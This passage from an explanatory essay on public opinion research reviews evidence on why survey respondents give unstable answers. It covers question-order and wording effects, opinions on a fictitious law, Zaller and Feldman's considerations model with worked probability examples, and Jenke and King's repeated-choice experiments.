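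(1 − *r*) × [*a*(1 − *b*) + *b*(1 − *a*)]

Swapping *a* and *b* leaves this unchanged, so it must be the same in both orders. With *a* = 0.50 for Clinton, *b* = 0.68 for Gore and *r* = 0.4, the rule predicts that Clinton rises to 57% when asked about second and Gore falls to 61%, which is very close to the poll.

It is still the wrong account of the poll. The rule implies that the two answers differ about 30% of the time, but they differed only 22% of the time, probably because people who trust a president tend to trust his vice-president anyway. The rule also implies that order effects should be larger where *a* and *b* are further apart. Kang reports that Wang and colleagues checked this across their surveys and found almost no relation, with a correlation of 0.04. Kang also proves that if several groups each satisfy the equality, so does a public made up of them in the same proportions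 in both orders. People with fixed opinions satisfy the equality, and so do people who toss a coin for every answer, so it is very weak evidence of how many people have attitudes.

Another of Schuman and Presser's experiments asked whether a married woman should be able to get a legal abortion if she wants no more children, and whether a woman should if there is a strong chance of a serious defect in the baby. Based on Smith's counts, approval for the woman who wants no more children was 61% when that question came first and 48% when it came second. Approval in the case of a defect was about 84% in either order. Nearly everyone who approved for the woman who wants no more children also approved in the case of a defect, so the drop raised the share of people who said yes to one question and no to the other, from 29% to 38%. Smith suggests that hearing about a defect first may change the meaning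 of the other question, by making it clear that no such special circumstance applies. If so, people understand that question differently depending on the order, and their views on abortion need not have changed.

Most questions do not affect each other in this way. Smith compared 358 questions that appeared in different contexts in the 1988 General Social Survey, a large American survey, and judged that only six showed real context effects. He thinks this count understates the problem because the survey kept closely related questions, which are the most likely to interact, together in a fixed order.

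### Opinions on laws that do not exist

In a study published in 1980, George Bishop and colleagues at the University of Cincinnati asked people in the Cincinnati area whether the 1975 Public Affairs Act should be repealed. There was no such act, but about a third of respondents agreed or disagreed. In other versions of the question, the interviewer first asked whether the respondent had an opinion, which is called a no-opinion filter. The share who gave an opinion then fell to a tenth or less.

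Nobody had an attitude towards the Public Affairs Act itself, so answers about it are the strongest candidates for nonattitudes, yet they were not simply random. Schuman and Presser asked about real but very obscure bills, such as the Monetary Control Bill, and concluded that many people guess what a bill is about from its name and then answer sensibly about the bill they have imagined. Someone who thinks the Monetary Control Bill is a measure against inflation, for example, may favour it for that reason. In 1995 the *Washington Post* asked about the Public Affairs Act again, telling some people that President Clinton wanted to repeal it and others that the Republicans in Congress did. More people gave an opinion than when the question named nobody, and they tended to follow their party.

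Patrick Sturgis and Patten Smith asked the British public about invented policies in a study published in 2010. People who said they were interested in politics were more likely to offer an opinion, while people who knew more about politics were somewhat less likely to. This shows that willingness to answer is not random, but the answers could still be, since a politically interested person might feel obliged to say something and then pick a side arbitrarily. The party experiment is better evidence on whether the answers are random, because it concerns which side people took.

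The Public Affairs Act results are also a problem for Converse's test, which assumes that a change of wording affects people who are torn but not people with no opinion. Nobody had an opinion on the Act, yet adding politicians' names changed people's answers. Naming a politician is a much larger change than softening a phrase, so Converse may still be right about slight rewordings. But a respondent whose answer changes with the wording may have an attitude only to something the new wording introduces, such as the politician, and not to the issue itself.

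A no-opinion filter seems to be a simpler but imperfect way to find people without attitudes. On real issues, Schuman and Presser found that it commonly moved around a fifth of the sample to "don't know", often without much changing the balance among the rest. However, Krosnick (1999) points out in *Survey Research* that people can also say "don't know" to avoid the effort of thinking. A survey without a filter collects opinions on imaginary laws, but adding one probably loses some real opinions from tired or hurried people.

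### Whether strong attitudes resist

If framing sensitivity were a sign of a missing attitude, people with strong attitudes should show little of it. Survey researchers had long assumed this. Converse wrote in 1974 that question form probably intrudes "most sharply on responses where attitudes are least crystallized". Krosnick and Schuman systematically tested the assumption with 27 experiments from national telephone surveys between 1974 and 1984. In each, random halves of the sample heard different versions or orders of a question. Everyone then answered a follow-up about how strongly they felt, how certain they were, or how much the issue mattered when they decided how to vote.

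The table gives the size of the framing effect, in percentage points, among people with stronger and weaker attitudes in seven of the experiments.

| Experiment | Measure of strength | Stronger | Weaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbid or allow speeches, December 1983 | Certainty | 17 | 19 |
| Forbid or allow speeches, April 1984 | Intensity | 22 | 0 |
| Order of abortion questions, August 1979 | Certainty | 10 | 28 |
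| Order of abortion questions, July 1983 | Certainty | 25 | 22 |
| Order of answers about oil supplies, late 1982 | Certainty | 9 | 18 |
| Blame for crime, agree/disagree or a choice, late 1982 | Intensity | 29 | 21 |
| Marijuana penalties, with or without a middle option, February 1976 | Intensity | 10 | 23 |

In the 1979 abortion experiment, question order affected people less if they were certain of their views, but four attempts to repeat the result failed, three with the abortion questions and one with a pair of questions about American and Japanese import restrictions. Krosnick and Schuman attributed the first result to chance. Across all 31 comparisons (some experiments had two measures of strength), people with weaker attitudes moved more in 15 and people with stronger attitudes in 16. The average difference was less than half a point. Their test statistic implies a margin of error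 of about 3 points either way, so they could have missed a small protective effect of strong attitudes but not a large one.

The evidence on certainty alone is less decisive. People who felt uncertain moved more than those who felt certain in six of nine comparisons, and by an average of 2.8 points across all nine, with a margin of error of about 6 points. The true difference could therefore be as much as 9 points. But the framing effects in those experiments averaged about 16 points, so even with a 9-point difference, people who felt certain would have moved by about 10 points.

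The oil question is unusual because it asks for a belief about the future. Respondents chose whether America's oil would run out in about 15 years or still be plentiful in 25. Hearing the "run out" answer last raised the share choosing it from 8% to 17% among people who called themselves very certain, and from 29% to 47% among the rest. The effect was twice as large among the less certain in percentage points, but about the same in odds, which slightly more than doubled in both groups. Krosnick and Schuman prefer to compare odds, because a share that starts close to zero has less room to move. Percentage points are more relevant for estimating how many people would change their answer if the order changed. Krosnick and Schuman calculated their overall average in percentage points and still found no difference, so that result does not depend on using odds.

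The one clear exception was the middle option. When interviewers offered "about the same as they are now" as an answer on marijuana penalties, the share choosing it rose from 15% to 38% among people without strong feelings, but only from 8% to 17% among those who felt strongly. The other two experiments of this kind gave similar results. People who care little about an issue tend to hold moderate views on it, so they are more likely to choose a middle answer when it is offered. They already held that position, but the shorter list of answers didn't include it.

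A similar explanation may work for "forbid" and "allow". *The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'* attributes the asymmetry to the way people translate similar attitudes into answers. "Forbid" sounds harsher than "not allow", so someone mildly opposed to the speeches could say no to both questions without any change in attitude. But this should mainly affect moderates, and the wording also moved people who felt strongly, though some of them may have been quite certain of a moderate view. Krosnick and Schuman concluded more broadly that most framing effects do not work the way they had supposed.

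### Later tests

Some studies did find that wording and question order have more effect on people with weak attitudes. Hippler and Schwarz reported in 1986 that, on the issue of salting snowy streets, the gap between answers to "forbid" and "allow" questions appeared mainly among people who were indifferent to the issue. Krosnick and Schuman thought this might be an artefact of the method. A more serious challenge came from Lavine, Huff and colleagues (1998), in *The Moderating Influence of Attitude Strength*. In their first experiment, earlier questions affected people with weak attitudes significantly more on one of two issues. In the third, they found the difference only when they measured strength with several questions rather than one.

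That could explain the earlier null result, because Krosnick and Schuman had relied on single follow-up questions. They had considered this objection and argued that even a poor measure of attitude strength should have produced a faint but consistent pattern, whereas their results pointed in both directions. This is a reasonable argument against a large hidden effect, but a true difference of a few points could easily have changed sign from one experiment to the next. Most likely, strong attitudes give some protection against the influence of earlier questions, but the protection is far from complete and detecting it requires a good measure of strength.

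Other results do not fit a single scale from weak to strong attitudes. *Carryover effects in attitude surveys* examined six issues with 1,174 respondents, and its abstract reports that earlier questions had more effect on people whose beliefs about an issue were both mixed and important to them. Such people are torn, which is nearly the opposite of having no attitude. The researchers' explanation, that earlier questions change what people have in mind, belongs to the theory of considerations. The effect of answer order seems to depend more on effort. Krosnick's review reports that people with weaker cognitive skills are more affected by it, and that they tend to pick early options from a printed list and late ones from a list read aloud. Someone who picks the last option they heard may have an opinion that they did not stop to consult.

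An answer that changes with the wording is weak evidence that a person has no attitude. It would be strong evidence only if people without an attitude changed their answers much more often than people with one. In the December 1983 experiment, the change in wording shifted answers by 17 points among people who were certain and by 19 points among those who were uncertain. If we treat these shifts as a rough guide to how many people moved, and start with equal numbers in each group, learning that a person moved raises the chance that he was uncertain from 50% to about 53%. This comparison covers only strong and weak attitudes. People with no attitude might behave differently, though answers to questions about the fictitious Public Affairs Act give no reason to expect them to ignore the wording.

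Repeating the identical question is more informative about the strength of an attitude than changing the wording. Krosnick and Schuman cite earlier work in which the same kinds of measure (certainty, importance and intensity) did predict how stable people's attitudes were over time. Someone can therefore hold a view that would last six months and still give a different answer today because the interviewer said "forbid" instead of "not allow".

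## Interview evidence that answers are built from considerations

A person who answers a survey question differently a month later may have no single answer to give. In 1981 the political scientist Jennifer Hochschild published long interviews with 28 people about equality. They readily answered fixed-choice questions, but when she let them talk they qualified, contradicted and took back what they had said. One of them, Vincent Sartori, could not decide whether the government should guarantee everyone an income. He thought most rich people did not deserve their wealth, which favored the guarantee, but he was angry at "welfare cheats" who refused to work, which counted against it.

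Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, took such people to be typical. They call any reason for favouring one side of an issue a consideration. The thought of waste at the Pentagon, for example, is a consideration for someone answering a question about defence spending. The theory has three axioms, which in plain words are:

- Most people hold considerations on both sides of most issues.
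- People answer a survey question by averaging the considerations that are in their minds at that moment.
- Chance partly determines which considerations come to mind, but those a person has thought about recently are somewhat more likely to.

Someone who rarely thinks about an issue and has to answer quickly may have only one consideration in mind, which then decides the answer.

Zaller (1992), in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*, made this part of a larger theory of where considerations come from. People who follow politics take in more of what politicians and the media tell them. They also know enough to notice and reject messages that conflict with their outlook. Zaller later explained in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out* (2012) that such people end up with mostly consistent considerations, which makes their answers more stable. Freeder and colleagues mention this as one possible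 reason people who knew where the parties stood gave much steadier answers in their panels.

### Ten considerations, three at a time

Suppose a woman holds ten considerations about raising government spending on services, six for and four against. When an interviewer asks her about it, three of the ten come to mind at random, and she gives the answer that most of the three support. Of the 120 possible sets of three, 20 contain three considerations for spending and another 60 contain two, so she has a two-in-three chance of answering "for".

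If she draws again from her reasons at a second interview, her two answers differ with probability 2 × 2/3 × 1/3 = 4/9, or 44%. That is close to the 50% expected from someone who tosses a coin, even though she has ten relevant reasons and a lasting lean towards spending, and has not changed between the interviews.

Her answers become more stable if more of the ten come to mind.

| Considerations that come to mind | Answers "for" | Two answers differ |
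|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 48% |
| 3 | 67% | 44% |
| 5 | 74% | 39% |
| 7 | 83% | 28% |
| 9 | 100% | 0% |

A more one-sided mix of considerations would make her answers more stable than a little extra thought would. If she held eight considerations for and two against, and only three came to mind each time, she would answer "for" 93% of the time and her two answers would differ only 12% of the time.

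The same example yields an order effect. Suppose a previous question about taxes ensures that one of her four considerations against spending is among the three that come to mind. The other two come from the remaining nine, of which six favour spending. She now answers "for" only if both favour spending, which happens in 15 of 36 cases, or 42%. If the previous question was about schools and ensured that one of her six considerations for spending came to mind, the figure would be 83%. These are extreme cases, because in the theory recent considerations are only somewhat more likely to come to mind. Neither question has persuaded her of anything, and it is hard to see why either answer should count as her real one.

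An earlier question would have no such effect on someone with nine considerations for and one against, since the other two that came to mind would always outnumber the one against. Order effects should therefore be largest among people with mixed feelings. The carryover study by Roger Tourangeau and colleagues, mentioned in the previous section, found roughly this. As Zaller and Feldman report its results, earlier questions shifted the answers of people who had mixed feelings about an issue they thought important by an average of 19 percentage points. The shifts ranged from 4 points on abortion to 36 on defence spending, while other people's answers did not shift. Measures of attitude strength may predict framing effects so poorly because a person can feel strongly about an issue and have strong reasons on both sides.

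### What people said was on their minds

The main evidence comes from the 1987 survey in which the school teacher changed his answer. In both May and June, interviewers asked whether the government should guarantee jobs and a good standard of living, whether it should provide more or fewer services, and whether it should make special efforts to help Black Americans.

A random half of the respondents answered each question first and then described what exactly had gone through their minds. With the other half, the interviewer read the question and, without waiting for an answer, asked what came to mind about each side of the issue, for example about the government ensuring a good standard of living, and then about letting each person get ahead on their own. The interviewer then reread the question and took the answer. Each respondent went through the same procedure in both months.

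The interviewers wrote down the remarks, and coders at the University of Michigan classified each one by the side it favoured and by its subject, using more than 140 categories. About three quarters of the remarks clearly favoured a side. When a second coder checked a tenth of the interviews, the two coders differed on 10 to 15% of cases. It was also hard to tell whether several remarks on the same side were separate considerations or one explained at length.

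People made an average of 3.7 remarks on each issue if they spoke before answering, and 2.9 if they spoke afterwards. Almost everyone who spoke first made at least one remark that the coders could classify, and even the least informed respondents averaged between 2 and 3.5. One might expect from Converse's account that a large part of the public would have no reaction to these issues, but then many people should have had nothing to say.

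Over the two interviews, 63 to 71% of people who discussed an issue before answering made remarks on both sides of it, compared with 26 to 42% of those who discussed it afterwards. When Zaller and Feldman also counted people who called the question tough or conceded something to the other side, the figures rose to about 75% for the first group and 36 to 48% for the second.

The lower range is probably an underestimate, because people explaining an answer they have just given have little reason to bring up the other side. The higher figure may be an overestimate, because the interviewer had asked about both sides by name, and a firm opponent of job guarantees might grant that some people need help only because the interviewer asked. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that mixed considerations are common, but the axiom that most people have them on most issues rests on the half of the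 sample that the interviewers prompted about both sides.

### Remarks, answers and stability

If people build their answers from what is in their minds, their remarks should match their answers. The correlation between the balance of remarks and the answer averaged about 0.40 when the remarks came first and about 0.70 when they came afterwards. It did not have to be positive. The psychologists Reid Hastie and Bernadette Park had argued that people often recall a verdict they reached earlier, in which case the thoughts they can report need not match it.

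The theory also predicts that people with mixed considerations will change their answers more. To test this, Zaller and Feldman gave each person a score on each issue. They took the difference between the numbers of liberal and conservative remarks the person had made across both interviews and divided it by the total number of remarks, including ambivalent ones. The score is 0 for someone whose remarks were evenly divided and 1 for someone whose remarks all favoured the same side. The table shows the share of people who answered the same way in both months, with the three questions combined.

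| One-sidedness of remarks | Spoke after answering | Spoke before answering |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (evenly divided) | 56% | 58% |
| 0.01 to 0.50 | 73% | 76% |
| 0.51 to 0.99 | 78% | 79% |
| 1 (all on one side) | 92% | 83% |

If the theory is right, stability should rise from 50% in the top row to 100% in the bottom row. It rises in both columns, but falls well short of 100% among those who spoke first. Zaller and Feldman attribute this to coding errors, which were more frequent in that half. Other errors occurred during the interviews. According to Zaller and Feldman's 1987 report, in about 5% of cases a person's remarks overwhelmingly favoured one side but the recorded answer was on the other. Either the respondent misspoke or the interviewer wrote down the wrong answer, and such people usually returned to the expected side a month later. These cases are ordinary measurement error and can be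 explained without a theory of considerations.

Answers were also more stable when people raised the same concerns both times. Among those who spoke after answering, everyone who repeated at least three concerns in June gave the same answer as in May, on all three questions. Of those who repeated none, 73 to 89% did, depending on the question. Most people whose remarks changed sides also raised new concerns, as the teacher did. Random slips in reporting a fixed attitude would not produce this pattern, because they would be unrelated to the concerns people raised.

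### Whether the reasons came first

The table would look much the same if people picked a side for no particular reason and then thought of something to justify it. Their remarks would match their answers, and those who switched sides would need new reasons, so they would have made remarks on both sides by the end of the second interview. The correlation is higher for remarks made after the answer, as one would expect if some of them were justifications, a possibility that Zaller and Feldman raised in 1987. Justification is less likely when people speak before answering, but it is still possible, because they have already heard the question and could have made up their minds.

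To avoid this problem, researchers can use only the May remarks to predict who will change their answer in June, since people can't have made those remarks to justify a June answer. Zaller and Feldman tried this and found that how one-sided a person's remarks were within a single interview barely predicted whether their answer would change. They concluded that the conflict mostly arises between interviews. Seeing the question as one about schools probably kept the teacher from thinking about bloated government.

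That is plausible, but it doesn't fit a simple random draw. Suppose half the public has six considerations for and four against, the other half has nine for and one against, and everyone reports the three that come to mind. People whose remarks are mixed will change their answer about 33% of the time, compared with about 9% for people whose remarks all agree. The remarks from one interview should help predict whether someone's answer will change. Coding errors would blur the difference between the two groups, but if that difference is really almost absent, then either considerations come to mind in clusters that favour the same side, or many of the remarks are justifications.

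In the 1987 report, people's May answers predicted their June answers better than the balance of their May remarks did. This is a further difficulty for the averaging rule. If people average their considerations, the remarks should be the better predictor, because they also show how close the decision was. Among people who spoke after answering, the remarks added almost nothing to the prediction on two of the three questions. Zaller and Feldman took this as tentative evidence that a single dominant consideration usually decides the answer, but the result fits equally well with people recalling a settled view and then commenting on it. By 1992 they had moved to the averaging rule, which allows for a single consideration when only one comes to mind. They also accepted that people may keep a running verdict on politicians, though they knew of no evidence that people do so for policies.

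Experiments are better evidence because the researcher supplies the consideration before the respondent answers. In *Experimental Tests of the Question-Answering Model of the Mass Survey Response*, Zaller (1990) kept the answer options of four policy questions the same and changed the reasons included in the questions. When a question about aid to the Contra rebels in Nicaragua mentioned the spread of communism, religious conservatives who often went to church were about one point more favourable, on a five-point scale, than people with no religion. When it mentioned promoting democracy instead, religion made no difference. Working-class people supported drilling for oil in Alaska more than middle-class people did only if the question mentioned petrol prices and layoffs. The other two questions, about a bomber aircraft and the death penalty, showed no such shift, and the two effects that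 did appear were less than twice their standard errors, so this is modest support for the theory.

He also compared bare questions with versions that gave an argument for each side. Adding the arguments reduced how much answers changed between two interviews by an average of 14% over five issues, which was only just statistically significant. On one issue, whether employers may test workers for drugs, he tried a third version that was long but contained no arguments. Answers to it were hardly more stable than answers to the bare question, so extra time to think probably doesn't explain the improvement.

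Other predictions did worse. If answers are more stable when more considerations come to mind, people who had to talk about an issue before answering should have given more stable answers. But in eight of nine comparisons in the 1987 survey, the correlation between their May and June answers was lower than for the half who did not have to talk first. Zaller and Feldman list this prediction as not confirmed. The comparison is unfair, because only the other half could easily say that they had no interest in the issue, which removed many of the least informed people from that half. Timothy Wilson and colleagues suggest another explanation, based on their experiments, in which asking people for their reasons made their reported attitudes less reliable. People who have to give reasons may neglect their feelings, which are harder to put into words. Zaller and Feldman also tried to shift approval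 of President Reagan by changing the surrounding questions, but the effect was very weak.

### One position or several

Even if considerations are real, the theory is hard to distinguish from Achen's model, in which a person has a fixed attitude and reports it with random error. The woman with ten considerations answers "for" two times in three, and so does a man who firmly favours spending but misreports his view one time in three. If each answer is independent of the last, an interviewer could not tell them apart from their answers, however many times the interview was repeated. Zaller and Feldman acknowledged in 1987 that the average of a person's considerations would be statistically indistinguishable from the "true attitude" that Achen's method estimates.

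The two accounts differ about the effect of the previous question. The woman's answers should depend on whether it was about taxes or schools, but pure misreporting gives no reason for the man's to. The accounts also differ about what it would mean to find the person's position. To say that the woman is really for spending because six of her ten considerations favor it assumes that the ten matter equally to her, and she may never have weighed them all together.

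Tourangeau and Kenneth Rasinski divide answering a survey question into four steps: the respondent decides what the question is about, searches memory for relevant thoughts, combines them into a judgement, and fits that judgement to one of the answers on offer. Achen's random error fits most naturally at the last step because, as Zaller remarks, nobody carries around the thought that he is a 6 on a seven-point scale of government services. When interviewers asked 1,352 Americans to place themselves on that scale in 1990 and again in 1992, 22% chose the same point both times and another 32% stayed on the same side or near the middle. Difficulty choosing a point on the scale could easily explain those small moves. It is less likely to explain the answers of the 17% who gave an opinion both times but changed direction.

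Zaller and Feldman suspected that the first step, interpreting the question, matters most. In 1987 they suggested it might be the only important step, because someone who takes a question about living standards to be about welfare cheats has largely decided how to answer. This view is closer to that of Achen, who blamed unstable answers on vague questions. But in Zaller and Feldman's account, a vague question lets a person answer from different concerns on different days, and each of these concerns may be genuine.

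Research on choices between gambles gives independent reason to doubt that people always have one fixed preference. In 1971 Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported that people often choose a gamble with a good chance of a small prize over one with a poor chance of a large prize, but then put a higher price on the one they rejected. Random error around a fixed preference should produce about as many reversals in the other direction, but there were far fewer. Slovic and others concluded that people often construct a preference when asked for one, using a method that depends on the question. For instance, asking for a price draws attention to the prize money. These findings support the general idea that people construct preferences, but not the specific claim that they sample considerations at random, because they can see all the relevant facts about both gambles.

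The theory also implies that there is usually something behind an unstable response, but it leaves open whether a store of mixed considerations amounts to a belief, which is part of Converse's question. One respondent in the 1987 survey mentioned both the work ethic and a duty to the needy in May and raised similar points on both sides in June, but changed her answer on job guarantees. Zaller and Feldman think she may have chosen at random between two real impulses. However, they concede in their 1987 report that the interviews cannot distinguish people who are deeply torn from people who glibly mention several ideas because an interviewer invited them to talk. Someone who mentions several ideas but gives no weight to any of them might as well be one of Converse's random answerers.

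## Repeating opinion and factual questions at short intervals

In the panel studies, weeks or years passed between interviews, so some people may simply have changed their minds. Jenke and King repeated questions within minutes in dozens of online surveys, reported in a working paper dated May 2026, which makes that explanation unlikely for their results. They trace much of the response instability to randomness in how people choose, and conclude that neither missing attitudes nor bad questions explain most of it.

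### The same choice twice in one survey

The design comes from *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments* (Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues, 2026). A conjoint question describes two options, usually imaginary candidates, by attributes such as party, age and race, and asks the respondent to pick one. After a few similar questions about other candidates, the respondent gets the original pair again. In that study, people picked the same candidate only about 75% of the time.

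Few people drop out in so short a time. Some might remember their first answer, but none of the 9,472 respondents in the surveys by Clayton and colleagues mentioned a repeated question. Jenke and King's *Supplementary Appendix* (2026) describes a more direct check with 106 people, in which those who said they remembered the candidates were no better at recalling their own choice than those who said they did not. If some people did remember their first answer and repeated it to be consistent, the design would understate instability.

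The average disagreement rate of 23.0% across 53 surveys may partly reflect answer order, because the two candidates usually swapped places the second time. Someone who always clicks the left-hand candidate would then count as having changed answers. If 5% of respondents did that, they would account for 5 of the 23 points.

For a historical comparison, Jenke and King used a 1948 panel study in Elmira, New York, which asked people about their vote twice, a month apart. Because some people left the panel, they estimate only that between 11% and 33% changed their answer. The midpoint, 22%, is almost the same as the modern average, and they conclude that instability has not fallen in 75 years. But there is no particular reason to favor the midpoint. If the low end assumes that none of the missing people changed their answer and the high end assumes that all of them did, then about 22% were missing,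 and only about 14% of those who answered twice changed their answer. The comparison is also imperfect because a real vote may well be steadier than a choice between imaginary candidates.

### Tests of the older explanations

Jenke and King reject the view that people lack preferences, mainly because of earlier research. Surveys have produced thousands of systematic, repeatable findings, and people are hard to persuade even when politicians and advertisers try. This is a good argument against the idea that everyone answers at random, but a weaker one against Converse's view that part of the public does so on each issue, because the rest could produce the systematic findings.

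They tested the effect of bad questions with four items that the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, had improved in 2008. The old question on defence spending, for instance, asked people to place themselves on a seven-point scale with only the ends described. The new one asks whether the government should spend more, less or about the same, and then how much more or less. Some respondents got the old version twice and others got the new version twice. With the new versions, instability rose slightly on two questions and fell by somewhat more on the other two, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

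Each experiment had only 106 to 120 people. If half got each version, the margin of error is at least 16 points on each comparison and about 8 points on the average of all four. Better wording could therefore remove a third of the instability without showing up in these experiments. Jenke and King also point out that most improvements in wording are meant to remove bias, and a bias that pushes both answers in the same direction barely changes the disagreement rate. This is true of loaded words, but not of the vague questions Achen complained about.

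Five further comparisons tested the theory that people answer from whichever considerations come to mind. If the preceding question partly determines what comes to mind, people should answer a repeated question more consistently when the same item precedes it both times. In one experiment, the preceding item was another pair of candidates. In the other four, it was a short passage followed by a question. One passage quoted a Democrat and a Republican on the value of young people in political leadership, and the other three concerned personal qualities, race and gender. Instability did not change significantly in any of the five comparisons.

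This result does not refute the theory, because identical primes don't necessarily make answers more stable. The woman described earlier, for example, has six considerations for government spending and four against, and three of the ten come to mind at a time.

| What comes before the question | Her two answers differ |
|---|---|
| Nothing that affects her considerations | 44% |
| A reminder of a reason for spending, both times | 28% |
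| A reminder of a reason against, both times | 49% |
| A reason for spending once, a reason against the other time | 56% |

A prime that supports a respondent's existing lean makes her steadier, while one that opposes it brings her closer to an even split. Among people with different leanings, these effects could largely cancel out. The theory clearly predicts greater stability only compared with people who get opposing primes, but the comparison group in these experiments saw other pairs of candidates.

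The primes may not have held people's considerations constant either. Jenke and King report that the age prime moved the first choice by 11 points and had almost no effect on the second, while the gender prime moved only the second, also by 11 points. They take this as a sign that primes shift the direction of answers without making them less random. But a prime that affects only one of the two answers can't be used to test what happens when people have the same considerations in mind both times. With four primes and two askings, one or both shifts could also be due to chance.

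### Randomness in choosing

If a person picks an option with probability *p* each time, and the two choices are independent, the general formula for the chance that he disagrees with himself is

2*p*(1 − *p*)

If a person answers a two-option question twice, choosing one option with probability *p* each time regardless of the earlier answer, the probability that the two answers differ is 50% when *p* is 0.5, 32% when it is 0.8 and 18% when it is 0.9. If everyone leaned equally strongly towards one option or the other, a disagreement rate of 23% would mean that each person picked their favoured option about 87% of the time. But the rate would also be 23% if 46% of people chose at random with equal probability each time and everyone else never changed their answer.

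The formula holds whatever makes the answers vary, but Jenke and King propose a specific cause. They assume that one option is better for the respondent, who doesn't know which and has only a degree of belief about it. They then need to explain how the respondent gets from that belief to an answer.

If a survey respondent always picks the option he thinks is more likely to be better, his answer stays the same as long as his belief does. Economists often model people as making a random error in judgement just before each choice, which can reverse the answer when the options are close. Psychologists have also found that people sometimes pick each option about as often as it is likely to be right, which is called probability matching. Someone who is 70% sure that candidate A is better would then vote for A 70% of the time. Always voting for A would be right 70% of the time, while matching would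 be right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Researchers have nevertheless observed matching in thousands of people, and in bees, fish and pigeons.

Jenke and King ran eight experiments to see whether people choose at random even when they know the odds. In the first, 215 people read that candidates A and B were running for each of four offices. For each office, there was a three in four chance that A was "better for you and the country", and respondents knew nothing else about the candidates. Anyone trying to make the best choice should vote for A all four times, but 45% of people divided their votes. Other versions favoured B, changed the odds, or first checked that people had understood the instructions. The share who chose inconsistently ranged from 45% to 66%, with an average of 50.5%.

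### Chance or hedging

A person who votes for A three times and B once may be following a plan. He might reason that B is probably the better candidate for about one office in four. Splitting his votes for this reason is a mistake, since he cannot tell which office it is, but the split isn't random, and he might repeat it if asked again.

Dividing votes can be sensible. Suppose a voter thinks there is a three in four chance that A is better for all four offices, and that otherwise A is worse for all four. If he votes for A every time, he makes three good choices on average but has a one in four chance of making none. If he gives one vote to B, the average falls to 2.5 but he is sure of at least one good choice, and a cautious voter might accept that. If whether A is better for one office is independent of whether it is better for the others, a vote for B is as risky as a vote for A, and dividing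 his votes doesn't reduce the uncertainty.

The way people divide their votes could help distinguish planning from chance, though the share who divide them cannot. If people matched probabilities independently for each office, 32% would vote for A four times, 42% three times and 21% twice. People with a plan would split three to one more often than that, and would do the same again.

One of the eight experiments gave people ten votes to divide between two candidates in a single election. It seems to have shown them candidate profiles instead of odds, judging by the appendix. A respondent who splits the votes seven to three may be reporting a mild preference exactly, and could give the same split every time.

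Two of the experiments avoid the problem of hedging across offices. In these, people answered a question about one election, then other questions, then the first question again with the odds for A and B swapped. In one of the two, the odds were nine in ten, so people who matched probabilities should have chosen inconsistently, picking the likelier candidate once and the other once, only 18% of the time. But at least 45% of people chose inconsistently in all eight experiments. Matching cannot explain so much inconsistency at those odds. It is more likely that many people missed the swap or clicked the same letter twice.

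Another experiment casts doubt on whether people's choices when given odds show how they answer ordinary questions. Some respondents saw the same two candidate profiles for all four offices, while others got only the odds. Jenke and King report more inconsistency in the second group. Telling people that B has a one in four chance may itself suggest giving B one vote in four. The experiments show that many people choose inconsistently when told which option is likelier to be better, but they are much weaker evidence that this tendency causes instability in opinion surveys.

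### Haste and difficult questions

People who spent about two seconds on a candidate question changed their answer about half the time, as often as if they had chosen at random. The rate fell to 22% among those who took about ten seconds, and more time made no further difference. Because careless people might be both quick and inconsistent, Jenke and King also randomly assigned time limits. People again changed their answers about 50% of the time with a two-second limit, and 26% of the time with a six-second limit. Haste therefore causes instability, but a good deal remains when people take their time.

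Attention also affects how often people change their answers. Among those who said they were not at all preoccupied with other concerns when the survey began, 21% changed their answer, compared with about 34% of those who were very preoccupied.

In another survey, Jenke and King repeated a range of questions and found that answers were less stable on questions that took longer to answer. Almost nobody changed their answer about their own gender, but 53% changed their answer to a long question about whether environmental regulation is too weak or too burdensome. That is still more stable than random guessing, which would change 86% of answers on a question with seven options. The questions varied in subject and number of options as well as difficulty, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of complexity.

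These results are evidence against the claim that instability is "intrinsic" to human beings. People can be almost perfectly consistent when they know the answer. Only 6.2% changed their answer about how preoccupied they were, even though that question had four options. Instability seems to depend on how hard the question is and whether the respondent has an answer ready, the factors that concerned Achen and Converse. The differences between questions also suggest that wording could matter more than the four small experiments showed.

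Some of the evidence even supports the idea that people build their answers from considerations. In two surveys, Jenke and King used webcams to follow where people looked as they made the same choice between candidates twice. The more a person's eye path differed between the two occasions, the more likely they were to change their answer. One would expect this if people noticed mostly the candidates' parties the first time and mostly their personal qualities the second, though some may just have read the table less carefully when it came back. Jenke and King accept that answers built from considerations can contribute to the randomness they describe, so they disagree with Zaller and Feldman less than the near-zero effect of the primes suggests.

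### What a choice between candidates measures

Most of these surveys asked about imaginary candidates, so respondents had no prior attitudes to them. A sample question in Jenke and King's conference slides describes two candidates for Congress by 13 attributes. One is a Republican who opposes abortion, favours citizenship or guest-worker status for undocumented immigrants, and wants to cut the military budget. The other is a Democrat who supports abortion rights, opposes that status for immigrants, and wants to maintain a strong defence. A voter with firm opinions on all three issues could still find this choice difficult, and could change his answer without changing any of those opinions.

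Jenke and King considered whether people change their answers because they like the candidates about equally. In a survey of 506 people, instability was higher when the candidates had more attributes in common, but it was still about 20% when they differed on all six attributes listed. They infer that something other than indifference must contribute. That may be right, but a respondent can like two candidates equally even if they differ in every respect, for example by preferring one for her party and the other for his character.

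Clayton and colleagues found notably more measurement error in conjoint questions than in traditional survey questions. So the 23% is a reasonable estimate of how often people reverse a complicated choice within minutes, but it is probably too high for a simple two-option question about a single policy. It also does not show how many people lack an attitude to any one policy, since most respondents had to weigh several at once.

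### Repeating questions of fact

Factual questions avoid some of these difficulties, because respondents do not have to trade one wish against another and researchers can ask them how certain they are. Graham (2022), in *Measuring Misperceptions?*, asked about certainty to find out whether people who give false answers in surveys firmly believe them. His questions covered government budgets, political controversies, the economy, science and the COVID-19 pandemic, according to George Washington University's *Poll Respondents Lack Confidence in False Beliefs*.

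Even people who said they were 100% certain of a false answer often failed to repeat it later. Graham reports substantial instability of this kind on climate change, the side effects of vaccines and the number of deaths from COVID-19. Answers were about equally unstable among people who were 100% certain that electrons are larger than atoms, or that lasers work by focusing sound waves. The rising death toll might have given people reason to change their COVID-19 answers, but the facts about electrons and lasers stayed the same, and people had no political reason to answer those questions falsely.

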